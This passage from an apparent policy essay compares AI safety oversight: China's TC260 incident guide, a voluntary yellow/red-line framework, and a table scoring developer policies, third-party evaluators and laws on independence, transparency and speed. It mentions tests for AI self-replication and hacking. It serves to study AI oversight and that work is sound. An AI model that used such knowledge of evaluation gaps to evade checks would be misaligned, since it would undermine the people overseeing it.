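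China's emergency law divides emergency management into four phases: preparation, monitoring, response and recovery. In September 2025 a national standards committee, known as TC260, issued a guide that applies these phases to companies offering generative AI. The guide sorts incidents into ten types and four levels of severity, and recommends automatic monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs. Companies are also supposed to review their own response after an incident.

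Zhang and colleagues want China to add frontier safety frameworks to the first two phases. A developer would announce which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it will do at each threshold, then run the tests at set intervals. They compare this to fire-resistant building codes, which prevent fires rather than help people escape them. In this version of emergency framing, the possibility of a crisis is a reason to write rules early, much as the PARTNERS trial researchers wrote their protocol before they knew which virus they would face.

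How well this would work is uncertain. Zhang and colleagues describe China's preparation for AI catastrophes as underdeveloped, and most existing rules concern harmful content and ordinary security. Developers of public chatbots must pass a government assessment before release, but part of it covers whether their models uphold "core socialist values," which has little to do with catastrophe. The TC260 guide is voluntary. Seventeen Chinese companies promised in December 2024 to test their models for safety, and DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for hacking ability and self-replication but has not published the results. Even if state reviewers are independent of the companies' commercial interests, the public may be unable to check the work of either.

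In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, released a voluntary framework that is closer to what Zhang and colleagues recommend. It sets "yellow lines," which call for extra protection and oversight, and "red lines," which can lead to limits on further development or release. The yellow lines could give a company time to prepare before it had to decide whether to stop. OpenAI had to design many of its controls for Astra after finding that it might already have crossed the more serious threshold.

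### The safeguards scored

The scores below are judgments of each safeguard as of early December 2026, based on the features that the successful medical safeguards shared. In October 2020, a public agency held the vaccine companies to a published numerical threshold. None of the safeguards scored here yet combines a threshold that specific with someone outside the company who can stop the work.

| Safeguard | Set in advance | Specific | Independent | Public | Fast |
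|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Critical threshold | Partly: the threshold was, but many detailed controls were not | Partly: it describes abilities but leaves "sufficiently" safe to judgment | No: OpenAI's leaders decide | Yes: OpenAI announced the Astra finding within a day | Yes: some work paused at once |
| Anthropic's current policy | Partly: it has thresholds but no general promise to pause | Partly: a doubling of research speed is a number, but hard to measure | Mostly no: outside review is limited | Partly: it publishes redacted risk reports | Partly: reports come every three to six months |
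| METR at Anthropic | No: no known finding triggers a pause | Partly: it estimates speed and risk | Mostly: METR takes no payment, but Anthropic can redact | Partly: conclusions appeared without most of the key evidence | Yes: it published a week after finishing |
| OpenAI's four assessors | Partly: the subjects are fixed, but no known finding triggers a pause | Yes for Apollo, which tests four stated claims; less so for others | Partly: OpenAI controls access, and Goodfire mainly serves its researchers | Partly: redactions and limits on internal models apply | Unknown: the pilots have only begun |
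| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Yes, but companies can amend their own frameworks | Partly: deadlines are exact, safety levels are not | Partly: the state enforces rules that companies write | Partly: frameworks are public, with redactions | Yes for reports; neither law sets up a quick way to stop a model |
| EU AI Act | Yes | Partly: companies define their own risk levels | Yes: the Commission can investigate and restrict a model | Partly: much of the information goes only to officials | Yes for reports; untested for restrictions |
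| China's emergency planning | Yes: preparation is its purpose | Partly: it grades incidents but has few tests for catastrophe | Partly: the state is separate from the companies but has its own political aims | Mostly no: important test results remain unpublished | Unknown: no AI catastrophe has tested it |
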